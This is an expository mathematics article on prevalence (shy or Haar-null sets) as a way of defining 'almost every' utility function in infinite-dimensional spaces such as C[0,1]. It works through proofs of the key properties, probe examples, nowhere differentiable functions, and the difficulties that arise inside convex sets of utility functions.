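# Prevalence and Haar-null sets: what "almost every utility function" can mean in infinite-dimensional spaces

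## Utility functions as points in a space without a uniform measure

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that an agent prefers. People who prove theorems about utility functions often want to say that a property holds for "almost every" one, meaning that exceptions exist but are negligible. The phrase has one accepted meaning when there are finitely many outcomes, but several competing meanings when there is a continuum of outcomes, and none of these carries over unchanged from the finite case.

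Prevalence is one of the competing ways to define "almost every." As Elekes and Nagy recount in *Haar null and Haar meager sets* (2016), the mathematician Jens Christensen introduced the underlying idea in 1972 under the name of Haar-null sets. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke arrived at it independently in *Prevalence* (1992). Both were looking for a definition that would work without a uniform notion of volume, which spaces of functions lack.

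### From lists of numbers to functions

Suppose an agent may get tea, coffee or water. A utility function on these three outcomes is a list of three numbers, such as (3, 1, 0), and so a point in three-dimensional space. With n outcomes, it is a point in Rⁿ. The standard measure of size in Rⁿ is Lebesgue measure, which generalizes length, area and volume to n dimensions. A property holds for "almost every" utility function if the functions that lack it form a set of Lebesgue measure zero. For instance, almost every utility function on three outcomes ranks them without ties. Each of the three possible ties, such as u₁ = u₂ for tea and coffee, defines a plane, and three planes together have zero volume.

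Lebesgue measure on R³ is not a probability measure, because the whole space has infinite volume, and the example doesn't specify how likely any agent is. But a set of Lebesgue measure zero has probability zero under every distribution that has a density, including every nondegenerate normal distribution. So in Rⁿ, reading "almost every" as "with probability one" rarely leads to a mistake.

Now let the outcome be a share x of a cake, from 0 to 1. A utility function is then a function u(x), which is continuous if small changes in the share make small changes in utility. The continuous functions on the unit interval make up the space C[0,1]. Sums and multiples of continuous functions are continuous, so C[0,1] is a vector space, and each of its points is a function. None of the functions 1, x, x², x³ and so on is a linear combination of the others. The space is therefore infinite-dimensional,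 and no finite list of coordinates can specify every point.

### The working vocabulary

A norm measures the length of a vector, and the distance between two vectors u and v is the norm of u − v. In C[0,1] the usual norm of u is the largest value of |u(x)|. The functions x and x² are 1/4 apart, because the gap between them is widest at x = 1/2. A ball of radius r around u contains every function in C[0,1] that differs from u by less than r at every x. A set is open if each of its points has a ball around it that lies inside the set.

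A space is complete when every sequence whose terms eventually get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. The rational numbers are not complete, since the sequence 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on approaches √2, which is not rational. The real line and C[0,1] are both complete. A Banach space is a complete normed vector space.

A dense set has members arbitrarily close to every point, as the rationals do on the real line. A space is separable if it has a dense set that is countable, meaning its members can be put in a single infinite list. C[0,1] is separable because the polynomials with rational coefficients are countable and come arbitrarily close to any continuous function. The space of all bounded functions on [0,1], including discontinuous ones, is not separable.

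A set is compact when every sequence in it has a subsequence converging to a point of the set. The interval [0,1] is compact, but the whole real line is not, because the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has no convergent subsequence. Every closed ball (a ball together with its boundary) in Rⁿ is compact, but no closed ball in an infinite-dimensional normed space is, which causes most of the difficulties described below.

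Borel sets are the sets built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. On the line, intervals, single points and the set of rationals are all Borel. A measure gives each Borel set a size from zero to infinity, and the size of a union of countably many non-overlapping sets is the sum of their sizes. Lebesgue measure is one example, and counting measure, which gives each set the number of its members, is another. A probability measure gives the whole space size 1. A null set is a set that lies inside a Borel set of measure zero. The rationals are null under Lebesgue measure because, for every ε > 0, we can cover the first rational with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, and so on, so that the intervals cover a total length of at most ε.

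Topology defines smallness without a measure. A set is nowhere dense when every ball contains a smaller ball that misses the set, as with the integers on the line. A meagre set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, so the rationals, a countable union of single points, are meagre. A residual set is the complement of a meagre set, so the irrationals are residual. By Baire's category theorem, a residual set in a complete space is dense, so the whole space is never meagre. The rationals are meagre and also have measure zero, but even on the line a set can be small in one sense and not the other.

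### Four properties worth keeping

Hunt and colleagues list what they want to preserve from Lebesgue's null sets:

1. A null set has no interior, which means that it contains no ball.
2. Every subset of a null set is null.
3. A countable union of null sets is null.
4. Every translate of a null set is null. (The translate S + v results from adding one fixed vector v to every member of S.)

Without the first, a property could hold for almost every utility function and yet fail for every function in a whole band around some u. The second means that when a claim holds almost everywhere, any weaker claim does too. The third does most of the work in proofs. If almost every u avoids a tie between the shares 1/3 and 1/2, and likewise for each other pair of rational shares, then almost every u avoids all of those ties at once. (Only countably many, though. A continuous function that rises and then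 falls must have ties somewhere.)

Under the fourth property, a negligible set stays negligible when we add the same function v to every utility function in it. For example, v could be a fixed bonus that makes larger shares more attractive. Without this property, the meaning of "almost every" would depend on which utility function we chose as the origin.

These minimum requirements do not determine a single notion of smallness. Nicolay starts from the same four in *Prevalence Theory* and observes that meagre sets also satisfy them in every Banach space and in some other spaces.

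### Infinitely many balls in a ball

The natural way to get all four would be a translation-invariant measure, which gives S and S + v the same size, as Lebesgue measure does on Rⁿ. In *Analysis and Probability on Infinite-Dimensional Spaces*, Eldredge (2016) gives a quick reason to doubt that an infinite-dimensional version exists. Doubling the radius of a ball in Rⁿ multiplies its volume by 2ⁿ, and no sensible number replaces 2ⁿ when n is infinite.

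We can make the doubt precise by counting balls. In Rⁿ a ball of radius r has 4ⁿ times the volume of a ball of radius r/4, so at most 4ⁿ disjoint small balls fit inside the large one. In C[0,1] infinitely many fit. For each n = 1, 2, 3, …, let hₙ be a tent of height 1 on the interval from 1/(n+1) to 1/n, and zero elsewhere. The tents do not overlap, so any two of them are at distance 1. Put a ball of radius r/4 around each function (3r/4)hₙ. The centres are 3r/4 apart, which is more than the r/2 needed for the balls to be disjoint, and since 3r/4 + r/4 = r, they all lie inside the ball of radius r around the zero function. Each centre describes an agent who cares only about getting a share within one narrow range.

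For other infinite-dimensional spaces the tool is Riesz's lemma, which Alexanderian (2023), in *On non-existence of Lebesgue-like measures in infinite dimension*, proves in a few lines. Let M be a finite-dimensional subspace and p a point outside it, at distance d > 0 from M. Choose m₀ in M with ‖p − m₀‖ ≤ 3d/2, and let x = (p − m₀)/‖p − m₀‖, a vector of norm 1. For every m in M,

‖x − m‖ = ‖p − (m₀ + ‖p − m₀‖m)‖ / ‖p − m₀‖ ≥ d / (3d/2) = 2/3,

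because the vector in the inner brackets belongs to M and so lies at least d away from p. Start from any unit vector x₁. The lemma yields an x₂ at least 2/3 away from the line through x₁, then an x₃ at least 2/3 away from the plane of x₁ and x₂, and so on without end, since finitely many vectors never fill an infinite-dimensional space. The points (3r/4)xₙ are then at least r/2 apart, and the balls of radius r/4 around them are disjoint and lie inside the ball of radius r.

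The rest of the proof, as Hunt and colleagues give it, is short:

1. Suppose a translation-invariant measure μ on a separable infinite-dimensional Banach space gives finite measure to some ball B of radius r.
2. B contains infinitely many disjoint balls of radius r/4. A translation carries any one of them onto any other, so all have the same measure α.
3. The sum α + α + α + … cannot exceed μ(B), which is finite. So α = 0.
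4. Because the space is separable, countably many balls of radius r/4 cover it. Each has measure zero, so the whole space has measure zero.

A translation-invariant measure on such a space is therefore either zero everywhere or infinite on every ball. Without separability the fourth step fails, but the third still gives a ball of measure zero, so the measure lacks the first of the four properties. The same problem arises if the measure is invariant under rotations instead of translations. *Introduction to Infinite Dimensional Statistics and Applications* (2023) uses the same counting argument for small balls around the coordinate vectors (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on in the space of square-summable sequences, where a rotation carries each ball onto the next.

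Some measures are infinite on every ball, such as counting measure. Eldredge calls these measures useless for analysis because they don't distinguish one open set from another. Subtler examples exist on every separable Banach space. *Constructive Analysis in Infinitely many variables* (2012) cites a theorem that supplies an invariant measure under which single points have size zero and at least one set has a positive finite size. *Existence of Infinite Product Measures* (2019) constructs an invariant measure normalised so that one chosen set has size 1.

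The null sets of a measure like that seem a poor basis for defining "almost every", because whether a set is null can depend on the unit of utility. Utility functions on outcomes numbered 1, 2, 3, … are sequences of numbers. Suppose a translation-invariant measure gives size 1 to the cube of sequences with all entries in [0, 1). This cube contains the smaller cube of sequences with all entries in [0, 1/2). Shifting the nth entry by 1/2 gives a copy of the small cube that still lies in the large one, and the copies for different n are disjoint. Infinitely many disjoint copies of equal size fit inside a set of size 1, so the small cube is null. But doubling every utility turns it into the large cube, which is not null, even though doubling changes nobody's preferences.

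### Asking only that null sets stay null

Property 4 requires only that translates of null sets be null, not that translates of every set have equal size. A measure with this property is called quasi-invariant. The bell curve on the real line is an example, since moving a set can change its probability but not whether that probability is zero. On Rⁿ, quasi-invariance works as well as translation invariance for defining "almost every". Umemura, in *Measures on infinite dimensional vector spaces*, shows that every nonzero, σ-finite quasi-invariant measure on Rⁿ has exactly the same null sets as Lebesgue measure. A measure is σ-finite if countably many sets of finite measure cover the space, so every probability measure is σ-finite.

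On an infinite-dimensional, locally convex topological vector space, the only σ-finite quasi-invariant Borel measure is zero. This covers every infinite-dimensional Banach space. Hunt and colleagues credit the result to Girsanov and Mityagin (1959) and to Sudakov (1959 and 1960). *On quasi-invariant measures in topological vector spaces* (Hogbe Nlend, 1997) gives a short proof, which is even shorter for a separable Banach space if Baire's theorem replaces one of the steps.

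Suppose μ is such a measure and is not zero. Then some compact, convex set K that is symmetric about the origin has positive measure. Let L be the union of K, 2K, 3K and so on. L is a vector subspace, and it has positive measure because it contains K. Compact sets contain no balls in infinite dimensions, so L is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. It is therefore meagre and cannot be the whole space, so some vector v lies outside L. The translates L + tv, one for each real number t, are pairwise disjoint, and by quasi-invariance each has positive measure. This is a contradiction, because there are uncountably many translates and a σ-finite measure can give positive measure to only countably many disjoint sets.

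If "almost every utility function" is defined by a probability measure on C[0,1], then whichever measure is chosen, some set of utility functions has probability zero while one of its translates has positive probability. Wiener measure, the distribution of Brownian motion paths, is an example. These paths start at 0, so the set of functions with u(0) = 1 has probability zero. Subtracting the constant 1 from each function in that set gives the set of functions with u(0) = 0, which has probability one.

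A measure on an infinite-dimensional space can still keep the same null sets under shifts in some directions. For an infinite sequence of independent standard normal variables, *Topics of Measure Theory on Infinite Dimensional Spaces* (2023) shows that a shift by (y₁, y₂, …) preserves null sets exactly when y₁² + y₂² + … is finite. Shifting every entry by 1 violates this condition. By the law of large numbers, the long-run average of the entries is 0 before that shift and 1 after it, each with probability one. Vershik notes in *Does there exist the Lebesgue measure in the infinite-dimensional space?* (2007) that the permitted shifts always form a set of measure zero. He also explains that Lebesgue measure generalises to Haar measure, which exists on every locally compact group (one in which each point has a compact neighbourhood). A theorem of André Weil gives the converse, that a separable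 group with a non-zero σ-finite measure invariant under all shifts must be locally compact. C[0,1] is separable but not locally compact, so it has no such measure.

Hunt and colleagues gave up the search for one measure and looked instead for a different description of Lebesgue's null sets that would still make sense for functions. Can such a description give "almost every utility function" a meaning that keeps all four properties? If so, would that meaning be a probability?

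## The case for prevalence: Haar-null sets and the definition of "almost every"

No single probability measure on C[0,1] keeps all its null sets null under translation, so the definition lets the measure depend on the set. Christensen (1972), in *On sets of Haar measure zero in abelian polish groups*, counted a set as negligible if at least one probability measure gives probability zero to the set and all its translates. Elekes and Nagy call such a measure a witness measure.

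The set of continuous utility functions on shares of a cake with u(0) = 1 is Haar-null. Wiener measure is not a witness, because it gives probability one to the translate consisting of functions with u(0) = 0. A simpler measure is the distribution of a random constant function whose value c is drawn uniformly from [0,1]. Every translate of the set consists of the continuous functions with u(0) = a for some number a, and c equals a with probability zero, so this measure is a witness.

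Christensen stated the definition for abelian Polish groups, which have a commutative addition, a complete metric and a countable dense subset. Every separable Banach space is such a group. The sets are called "Haar-null" because, when the group is locally compact, Christensen's negligible sets are exactly the sets of Haar measure zero.

### The first application

Christensen soon applied the definition to Lipschitz maps. A map f is Lipschitz if, for some constant L, the distance between f(x) and f(y) is never more than L times the distance between x and y. Rademacher proved in 1919 that a Lipschitz map from Rⁿ to Rᵐ is differentiable almost everywhere. *Measure Theoretic Zero Sets in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Applications to Differentiability* (Christensen 1973) extends the theorem to Lipschitz maps on Banach spaces, where "almost everywhere" means outside a Haar-null set.

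The result depends on what "differentiable" means. A Gateaux derivative of f at x is a continuous linear map that approximates the change in f along each fixed direction. For a Fréchet derivative, the approximation must be uniformly good over all directions. Hunt and colleagues note that the infinite-dimensional theorem is false for the Fréchet derivative but true for a slightly weaker one.

The norm f(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| + … on ℓ¹, the space of absolutely summable sequences, shows the difference. It is Lipschitz with L = 1. At a point where every xᵢ is nonzero, its Gateaux derivative sends h to ±h₁ ± h₂ ± …, with the signs of the xᵢ. A step that flips the sign of one entry xᵢ has length 2|xᵢ| and leaves f unchanged, but the linear approximation falls by 2|xᵢ|. The error is therefore as large as the step. Since xᵢ tends to 0 along the sequence, such steps can be arbitrarily small, so no Fréchet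 derivative exists. At a point where some xᵢ = 0, f has a kink and neither derivative exists. For each i, the set of points with xᵢ = 0 is negligible, because a random multiple of the ith coordinate vector is a witness. Countable unions of negligible sets are negligible (the proof is below), so f is Gateaux differentiable almost everywhere, though it is Fréchet differentiable nowhere.

Phelps later proved a version with a stricter notion of negligible, which requires a Borel set to be null for every nondegenerate normal distribution on the space. Meagre sets cannot replace Haar-null sets in extending the classical differentiability theorem. As Shi (1997) points out in *Measure-theoretic notions of prevalence*, some Lipschitz functions on Banach spaces are not differentiable at any point of a residual set.

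### The same definition twenty years later

Hunt, Sauer and Yorke came to the definition from dynamical systems, where they wanted to be able to write that almost every smooth map has some property. They worked in a vector space V with a complete metric under which addition and scalar multiplication are continuous. In their terms, a measure μ on V is transverse to a Borel set S if

1. some compact set U satisfies 0 < μ(U) < ∞, and
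2. μ(S + v) = 0 for every v in V.

A Borel set is shy if some measure is transverse to it, and any subset of a shy Borel set is also shy. John Milnor suggested the word "shy". A prevalent set is the complement of a shy set. Hunt and colleagues say that "almost every" element of V has a property when the property holds on a prevalent set.

The first condition allows convenient measures with infinite total size, such as length along a whole line. We can restrict any such μ to U and divide by μ(U) to get a probability measure that is still transverse to S, so transverse measures and witness measures are interchangeable. Every probability measure on a complete separable metric space meets the first condition because, as Elekes and Vidnyánszky (2018) remark in *Haar null sets without Gδ hulls*, it gives positive probability to some compact set.

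In a 1993 addendum, Hunt and colleagues acknowledged Christensen's priority and thanked Borwein, Kalton and Dudley for pointing out the earlier work. They described his definition as equivalent to theirs in the separable case. They explained that earlier authors had mostly studied arbitrary Banach spaces, whereas their own aim was to prove theorems about almost every function in a particular space. They saw their contribution as making explicit how to prove such theorems using ordinary Lebesgue measure on a finite-dimensional subspace.

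The 1992 paper thanks P. M. Fitzpatrick for pointing out a 1972 article by Quinn and Sard, which has a concept close to a local version of shyness. Three groups working on different problems therefore arrived at almost the same definition. This is some evidence that the definition is natural, though what one can prove about it is better evidence.

### Agreement with Lebesgue measure in Rⁿ

A definition of "almost every" for functions should agree with the usual one in Rⁿ. Prevalence does, because a subset of Rⁿ is shy exactly when it has Lebesgue measure zero.

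One direction is immediate. If a Borel set S has Lebesgue measure zero, so do its translates, and the uniform distribution on the unit ball is a witness. For the other direction, let μ be a probability measure that is a witness for S, and let λ be Lebesgue measure. Consider all pairs (x, y) with x + y in S, and measure this set of pairs with μ in the first coordinate and λ in the second. Tonelli's theorem allows us to integrate in either order:

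∫ μ(S − y) dλ(y) = ∫ λ(S − x) dμ(x).

On the left, μ(S − y) is zero for every y because μ is a witness. On the right, λ(S − x) equals λ(S) for every x because Lebesgue measure is translation-invariant. Therefore λ(S) = 0.

The argument uses only the invariance of λ, so it works equally well for Haar measure on a locally compact group. It also shows that if any measure is a witness for S in Rⁿ, then Lebesgue measure is one too. In infinite dimensions no measure can take the place of λ, and the witness has to be chosen separately for each set.

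### The four properties

Every subset and every translate of a shy set is shy, directly from the definition. A shy set S also contains no ball. Let μ be a witness for S supported on a compact set. For any ε > 0, finitely many balls of radius ε cover the compact set, so at least one of them has positive measure. Restricting μ to that ball gives a witness supported on a set of diameter at most 2ε. If S contained a ball of radius greater than 2ε, some translate of S would contain this whole set and so have positive measure, which contradicts the definition of a witness.

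Unions are harder, because S and T may have different witnesses μ and ν. We need one measure that works for both. Draw x from μ and, independently, y from ν. The distribution of x + y is the convolution μ ∗ ν. For any v,

(μ ∗ ν)(S + v) = ∫ μ(S + v − y) dν(y) = 0,

since for each fixed y the integrand is the μ-measure of a translate of S. By symmetry, T + v also has measure zero. So μ ∗ ν is a witness for S and T together, and the union is shy.

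The same calculation connects prevalence with probability. Let ν be any prior, that is, any probability measure on the space of utility functions, and let S be a shy set with witness μ. Draw a utility function from ν and add an independent error drawn from μ. The sum lies in S with probability zero. We can choose μ to be concentrated on an arbitrarily small set and translate it to lie near the origin, so the error can be as small as we like. Every prior is therefore arbitrarily close to another prior under which S has probability zero. This seems to me the best argument that a shy set of utility functions is negligible in a sense relevant to probability, because however an agent came by its utility function, a tiny random error of a suitable kind would remove it from the set.

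For countably many shy sets S₁, S₂, S₃, … the idea is to add infinitely many independent errors:

1. Choose a witness μₙ for each Sₙ. Shrink and translate it so that it lives on a compact set that contains the origin and has diameter at most 2⁻ⁿ.
2. Draw xₙ from μₙ, independently for each n. Because xₙ is within 2⁻ⁿ of the origin, the partial sums of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + … get arbitrarily close to one another.
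3. The space is complete, so the partial sums have a limit in the space. Let μ be the distribution of this limit.
4. For each n, the limit is xₙ plus an independent remainder, so μ is the convolution of μₙ with another measure. By the calculation for two sets, μ is a witness for Sₙ. This holds for every n, so μ is a witness for the union.

Step 3 would fail in the space of polynomials on [0,1], which is not complete. For each n, the set of polynomials of degree at most n has a witness there, because if we add a random multiple of xⁿ⁺¹ to any polynomial, at most one value of the multiplier gives a polynomial in the set. Every polynomial has some degree, so the whole space is a countable union of these sets. When the space is complete, all four properties of Lebesgue's null sets carry over.

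### Compact sets are shy

Every compact set in an infinite-dimensional space is shy, whereas in Rⁿ a compact set such as a closed ball can have positive measure. Hunt and colleagues prove this by finding a direction v such that every line in that direction meets the compact set S in at most one point. The uniform distribution on a segment in direction v is then a witness, because any translate of S meets the segment in at most one point, which has probability zero.

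A direction v is unsuitable if some line in that direction meets S in two distinct points x and y, in which case v = α(x − y) for some real number α. For each whole number N, the vectors α(x − y) with |α| ≤ N and x, y in S form a compact set, because they are the continuous image of a compact set. The unsuitable directions lie in the union of these sets over all N. Compact sets are nowhere dense in infinite dimensions, so this union is meagre and does not fill the space. The proof therefore uses topological genericity to find a suitable direction, which then establishes a measure-theoretic result.

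A second proof shows more plainly why compact sets are thin. Elekes and Nagy extend a theorem of Matoušková, by which a Borel set is shy if and only if, for every ε > 0 and every ball around the origin, some probability measure on that ball gives each translate of the set a probability below ε. In C[0,1], take the non-overlapping tents hₙ of height 1. The functions rh₁, rh₂, rh₃, … are all at distance r from one another. A compact set C can be covered by some finite number N of balls of radius r/2, and so can each of its translates. Each ball contains at most one of these functions, so a function chosen at random from the first M lies in a given translate of C with probability at most N/M, which is as small as we like for large M.

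This result means that "almost every", in the sense of prevalence, does not imply "with probability one". For each n, any probability measure on a complete separable metric space gives probability above 1 − 1/n to some compact set Kₙ. The union of the sets Kₙ has probability one, and it is shy because it is a countable union of compact sets. Every prior on C[0,1] therefore gives probability one to some shy set. For any shy set named in advance, adding a suitable small random error to the prior gives that set probability zero, but the new prior still gives probability one to another shy set.

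It also excludes many utility functions that people use. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, the functions with |u(x)| ≤ N and Lipschitz constant at most N form a compact subset of C[0,1]. The set of all Lipschitz functions is the union of these subsets over N, so it is shy, and it contains every continuously differentiable utility function on the unit interval.

### Probes

To prove that a property is prevalent, one has to find a witness for its exceptions. Hunt and colleagues recommend trying Lebesgue measure on a finite-dimensional subspace P, which they call a probe. In practice, one takes an arbitrary function f, adds a linear combination of a few fixed functions, and shows that the sum has the property for all coefficients outside a set of Lebesgue measure zero. Because f is arbitrary, this covers all the translates at once.

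For example, almost every integrable function on [0,1] has a nonzero integral. The probe is the line of constant functions. Adding a constant c to a function f adds c to its integral, so the integral of f + c is zero for exactly one value of c, and a single point has length zero. The constants also belong to C[0,1] and to the spaces of smooth functions, so the same proof works in those spaces.

Ties between outcomes work in the same way. If we add cx to a utility function u on cake shares, the shares 1/3 and 1/2 tie only when c = 6(u(1/3) − u(1/2)). Every other pair of rational shares also ties for only one value of c, so almost every continuous utility function has no ties between rational shares.

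The second of the three standard examples is that almost every sequence in ℓ², the space of square-summable sequences, has a divergent sum a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …. The probe is the line spanned by (1, 1/2, 1/3, …), which belongs to ℓ² although its own sum diverges. If the sums of aᵢ + s/i and aᵢ + t/i both converged for two different numbers s and t, their difference, the sum of (s − t)/i, would also converge, which it does not. So for any given sequence, there is at most one multiple of (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) that can be added to give a convergent sum. The sequences with convergent sums are still dense in ℓ², because they include every sequence with finitely many nonzero entries.

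Elekes and Nagy use a similar subtraction to prove that almost every continuous function is monotone on no interval. Let I be an interval and φ a continuous function with infinite total variation on I. If u + sφ and u + tφ were both monotone on I, their difference (s − t)φ would have finite variation on I, which is possible only if s = t. We need to consider only the countably many intervals with rational endpoints.

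The increasing functions form a shy set in C[0,1], which is a problem for a theory of preferences. An agent who always prefers more cake to less has an increasing utility function, so a statement that holds for almost every continuous utility function may fail for every such agent. Economists who want to study only these agents need a version of shyness that works within a convex set, which Anderson and Zame later supplied.

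Among twice continuously differentiable utility functions on [0,1], almost every one has a nonzero second derivative wherever its first derivative is zero, so its stationary points are isolated. The probe is the line spanned by x. Adding cx changes the first derivative from u′ to u′ + c and does not change the second derivative. The condition therefore fails only if u′ = −c at some point where u″ = 0, and by Sard's theorem the set of such c has measure zero. Hunt and colleagues prove a more general statement, that for almost every function on the line with k continuous derivatives, no two of the function and its first k derivatives are zero at the same point. Their probe consists of the polynomials of degree at most k. It is unclear whether any single probe works for infinitely differentiable functions, but a probe is sufficient for prevalence, not necessary, so they combine the results for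 all k using the countable union theorem.

### Nowhere differentiable functions

Banach showed that the continuous functions with no derivative at any point form a residual set. Hunt (1994), in *The Prevalence of Continuous Nowhere Differentiable Functions*, proved that almost every continuous function, in the sense of prevalence, has no derivative at any point.

No one-dimensional probe can establish this. Suppose a continuous function g spanned such a probe. Let f(x) = −xg(x), and add λg for some λ between 0 and 1. The sum is (λ − x)g(x), which is zero at x = λ. Its difference quotient there is

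(λ − x)g(x) / (x − λ) = −g(x),

which tends to −g(λ) as x approaches λ, because g is continuous. So f + λg has a derivative at the point λ. This happens for every λ in [0,1], and the exceptional values have length 1 or more instead of zero.

The trouble is that a function has a whole interval of points at which it might be differentiable, and a single coefficient can be tuned to each of them in turn. With two coefficients, the exceptional pairs no longer fill an area. Hunt used the functions

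g(x) = Σ cos(2ᵏπx)/k² and h(x) = Σ sin(2ᵏπx)/k², summed over k = 1, 2, 3, ….

Every combination αg + βh, other than zero, is nowhere differentiable. More precisely, on any interval of length 1/N it varies by at least a constant multiple of r/(log N)², where r is the distance of (α, β) from the origin. The rest is a counting argument:

1. If a continuous function on [0,1] has a derivative at x, then for some whole number m it changes by at most m|y − x| between x and any other point y. Fix m and an arbitrary continuous f.
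2. Divide [0,1] into N intervals of length 1/N. Suppose that for two pairs of coefficients, f + αg + βh satisfies the bound in step 1 at some point of the same small interval. Each of the two sums varies by at most 2m/N on that interval, so their difference varies by at most 4m/N.
3. The difference is a combination of g and h alone, since f cancels. By the lower bound on its variation, the two pairs of coefficients are within a constant times m(log N)²/N of each other.
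4. The exceptional pairs for one small interval therefore fit in a disc of area at most a constant times m²(log N)⁴/N². For all N intervals together the area is at most a constant times m²(log N)⁴/N, which tends to zero as N grows.
5. So the exceptional pairs for each m have area zero, and so does their union over all m.

With one coefficient, step 4 would give N intervals of length proportional to (log N)²/N, and their total length would not shrink.

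Elekes and Nagy present a second proof, by Holický and Zajíček, which uses Wiener measure as the witness. If a function has a finite right-hand derivative somewhere, then for some k and all large n it changes by less than 4k/n over each of three successive intervals of length 1/n. The changes in a Brownian path over these intervals are independent and normal with variance 1/n. Each falls within a given range of width 8k/n with probability at most a constant times k/√n, wherever the range is centred, so all three do with probability at most a constant times k³/n^(3/2). The three intervals could begin at about n places, so the total probability is at most a constant times k³/√n, which tends to zero as n grows. Adding a fixed function to the path only moves the centres of the ranges, so the bound holds for every translate. Wiener measure cannot define "almost every" by itself, but it can be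 a witness when the estimate holds regardless of shifts.

### Which sets a witness can measure

The definition involves the measure of S and of its translates, so S cannot be an arbitrary set. But Borel sets alone are not enough. Mauldin (1979) showed in *The Set of Continuous Nowhere Differentiable Functions* that the set in his title is not Borel, so its complement, the set of exceptions in Hunt's theorem, is not Borel either. Hunt and colleagues therefore ask only that the exceptions lie inside a shy Borel set.

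Christensen (1977), in *Measure theoretic zero sets in infinite dimensional spaces and differentiability*, instead requires the set to be universally measurable, meaning that for every probability measure μ, the set lies between two Borel sets of equal μ-measure. These Borel sets may change with μ, so the condition is weaker than being Borel. Later authors call a set generalised Haar null if it lies inside a universally measurable set that has a witness.

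Every shy set is generalised Haar null, but Elekes and Vidnyánszky proved that the converse fails in every abelian Polish group that is not locally compact, including C[0,1]. They construct a universally measurable set P that has a witness, although no Borel set containing P has one. For each probability measure μ supported on a compact set, they take uncountably many translated copies of that compact set and put at most one point of each copy into P. They space the copies so widely that any translate of one fixed compact set C meets at most one of them. Each translate of C then contains at most one point of P, so any probability measure on C that gives single points probability zero is a witness for P. But they choose the points so irregularly that, for every μ, any Borel set containing P covers a part of positive measure in at least one of the copies made for μ, and so μ is not a witness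 for that Borel set.

The difference rarely matters in practice, as Elekes and Vidnyánszky remark, because almost all applications concern Borel sets. The two definitions also agree for continuous images of Borel sets, by a theorem of Solecki. So a theorem about "almost every utility function" is unlikely to depend on which definition it uses.

Some measurability condition is essential, however. Elekes and Nagy describe what happens without one, even in the plane. Davies split the plane into countably many sets S₁, S₂, S₃, … and chose a direction for each so that any line in the nth direction meets Sₙ in at most one point. Length along a segment in that direction would be a witness for Sₙ. If that were enough to make Sₙ negligible, the whole plane would be a countable union of negligible sets.

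### A sufficient condition

Many sets are neither shy nor prevalent, just as a half-plane in R² is neither null nor the complement of a null set. In Rⁿ, any family of disjoint Borel sets of positive Lebesgue measure is countable. Christensen asked whether a family of disjoint sets that are not shy must also be countable. *Examples of non-shy sets* (1994) gives uncountable families in many groups that are not locally compact, and Shi reports Solecki's theorem that such families exist in every Polish group that has an invariant metric and is not locally compact. Since no probability measure gives positive probability to uncountably many disjoint sets, "not shy" cannot mean "of positive probability" under any one prior.

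A small change to a question can move it into this middle ground. Almost every continuous function on [0,1] has no finite derivative at any point. But if we also count infinite derivatives, the set of functions with a derivative somewhere is neither shy nor prevalent, by a result that Elekes and Nagy cite. Hunt and colleagues propose upper and lower densities for grading such sets, but their main definition does not classify them.

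Hunt and colleagues claim only that a property that holds on a prevalent set holds almost everywhere. They say their definition "may not characterize all sets for which the label" of "almost every" is appropriate, and they expect that other contexts may call for more general definitions. On their view, proving that the exceptions to a claim about utility functions are shy is therefore enough to justify the words "almost every", but the words may still be appropriate if the exceptions are proved not to be shy.

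## Prevalence inside convex sets of utility functions

Economists usually restrict the class of utility functions before they ask what almost every one is like. If an agent never prefers less cake to more, the utility function u is increasing, meaning here that u(x) ≤ u(y) whenever x < y, so flat stretches are allowed. If the agent is averse to risk, u is concave, meaning that no chord of its graph rises above the graph. The set of increasing functions and the set of concave functions are both convex, meaning that each contains every weighted average of its members.

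In C[0,1], the functions that are monotone on some interval form a shy set. This set contains every increasing function and every concave function, since a concave function is monotone on each side of its peak. So for any property, the increasing functions that have it form a shy set, and so do the increasing functions that lack it. For example, it is true both that almost every continuous function, if it is increasing, is strictly increasing, and that almost every continuous function, if it is increasing, is constant.

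Anderson and Zame (2001), in *Genericity with Infinitely Many Parameters*, explain that economists can seldom apply the 1992 definition directly because the objects they study tend to fill only a small part of a vector space, typically a cone or an order interval. A cone contains every positive multiple of its members, as the set of increasing functions does. An order interval consists of everything between two fixed bounds.

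Whether an order interval is shy depends on the space. In C[0,1], the set of functions with values between 0 and 1 is not shy, because it contains a ball around the constant 1/2. In the space of integrable functions on [0,1], the corresponding set is shy, and the line of multiples of 1/√x is a probe. For any integrable g, at most one function of the form g + t/√x has values between 0 and 1, because the difference between two such functions, (s − t)/√x, is bounded only if s = t.

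### Why a smaller subspace is not enough

This problem is easy to fix in finite dimensions. The possible probabilities of getting tea, coffee and water form a triangle in R³. The triangle has zero volume but positive area in the plane p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1, so we can use area instead. More generally, for a convex set C in Rⁿ we can use Lebesgue measure on the smallest affine subspace that contains C (a point, line, plane or higher-dimensional analogue, not necessarily through the origin). This works because C always contains a ball of that subspace.

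Stinchcombe (2002), in *Some Genericity Analyses in Nonparametric Statistics*, shows that the remedy fails in infinite dimensions. Let X be the space of absolutely summable sequences, and let Δ be the set of nonnegative sequences in X that sum to 1. These are the probability measures on the natural numbers. They also describe utility functions, because if u increases from 0 at the worst of a sequence of outcomes towards a limit of 1, the successive gains in utility form a member of Δ. The set Δ is shy in X because all members of a translate of Δ have the same sum, so the translate meets the segment from the zero sequence to (1, 0, 0, …) in at most one point.

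Stinchcombe takes the smallest affine subspace containing Δ to be the whole of X. Strictly, it is the set of sequences in X with total 1, and the segment does not lie in it. The conclusion still holds, but it needs a different witness:

1. Set the first outcome aside and divide the others into blocks, with 4ᵏ outcomes in the kth block for k = 1, 2, 3, ….
2. Form a random sequence y by putting 2 on the first outcome and −1/2ᵏ on one outcome drawn at random from the kth block, for every k. All other entries are 0. The total is 2 − 1 = 1.
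3. If y belongs to a translate Δ + v, then y − v has no negative entries. So v is at most −1/2ᵏ at the outcome drawn from the kth block.
4. Let ‖v‖ be the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. At most 2ᵏ‖v‖ of the 4ᵏ outcomes in the kth block can have so large an entry, so the probability of drawing one of them is at most ‖v‖/2ᵏ.
5. This holds for every k, so y lies in Δ + v with probability zero.

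Δ is therefore shy even in the smallest affine subspace that contains it.

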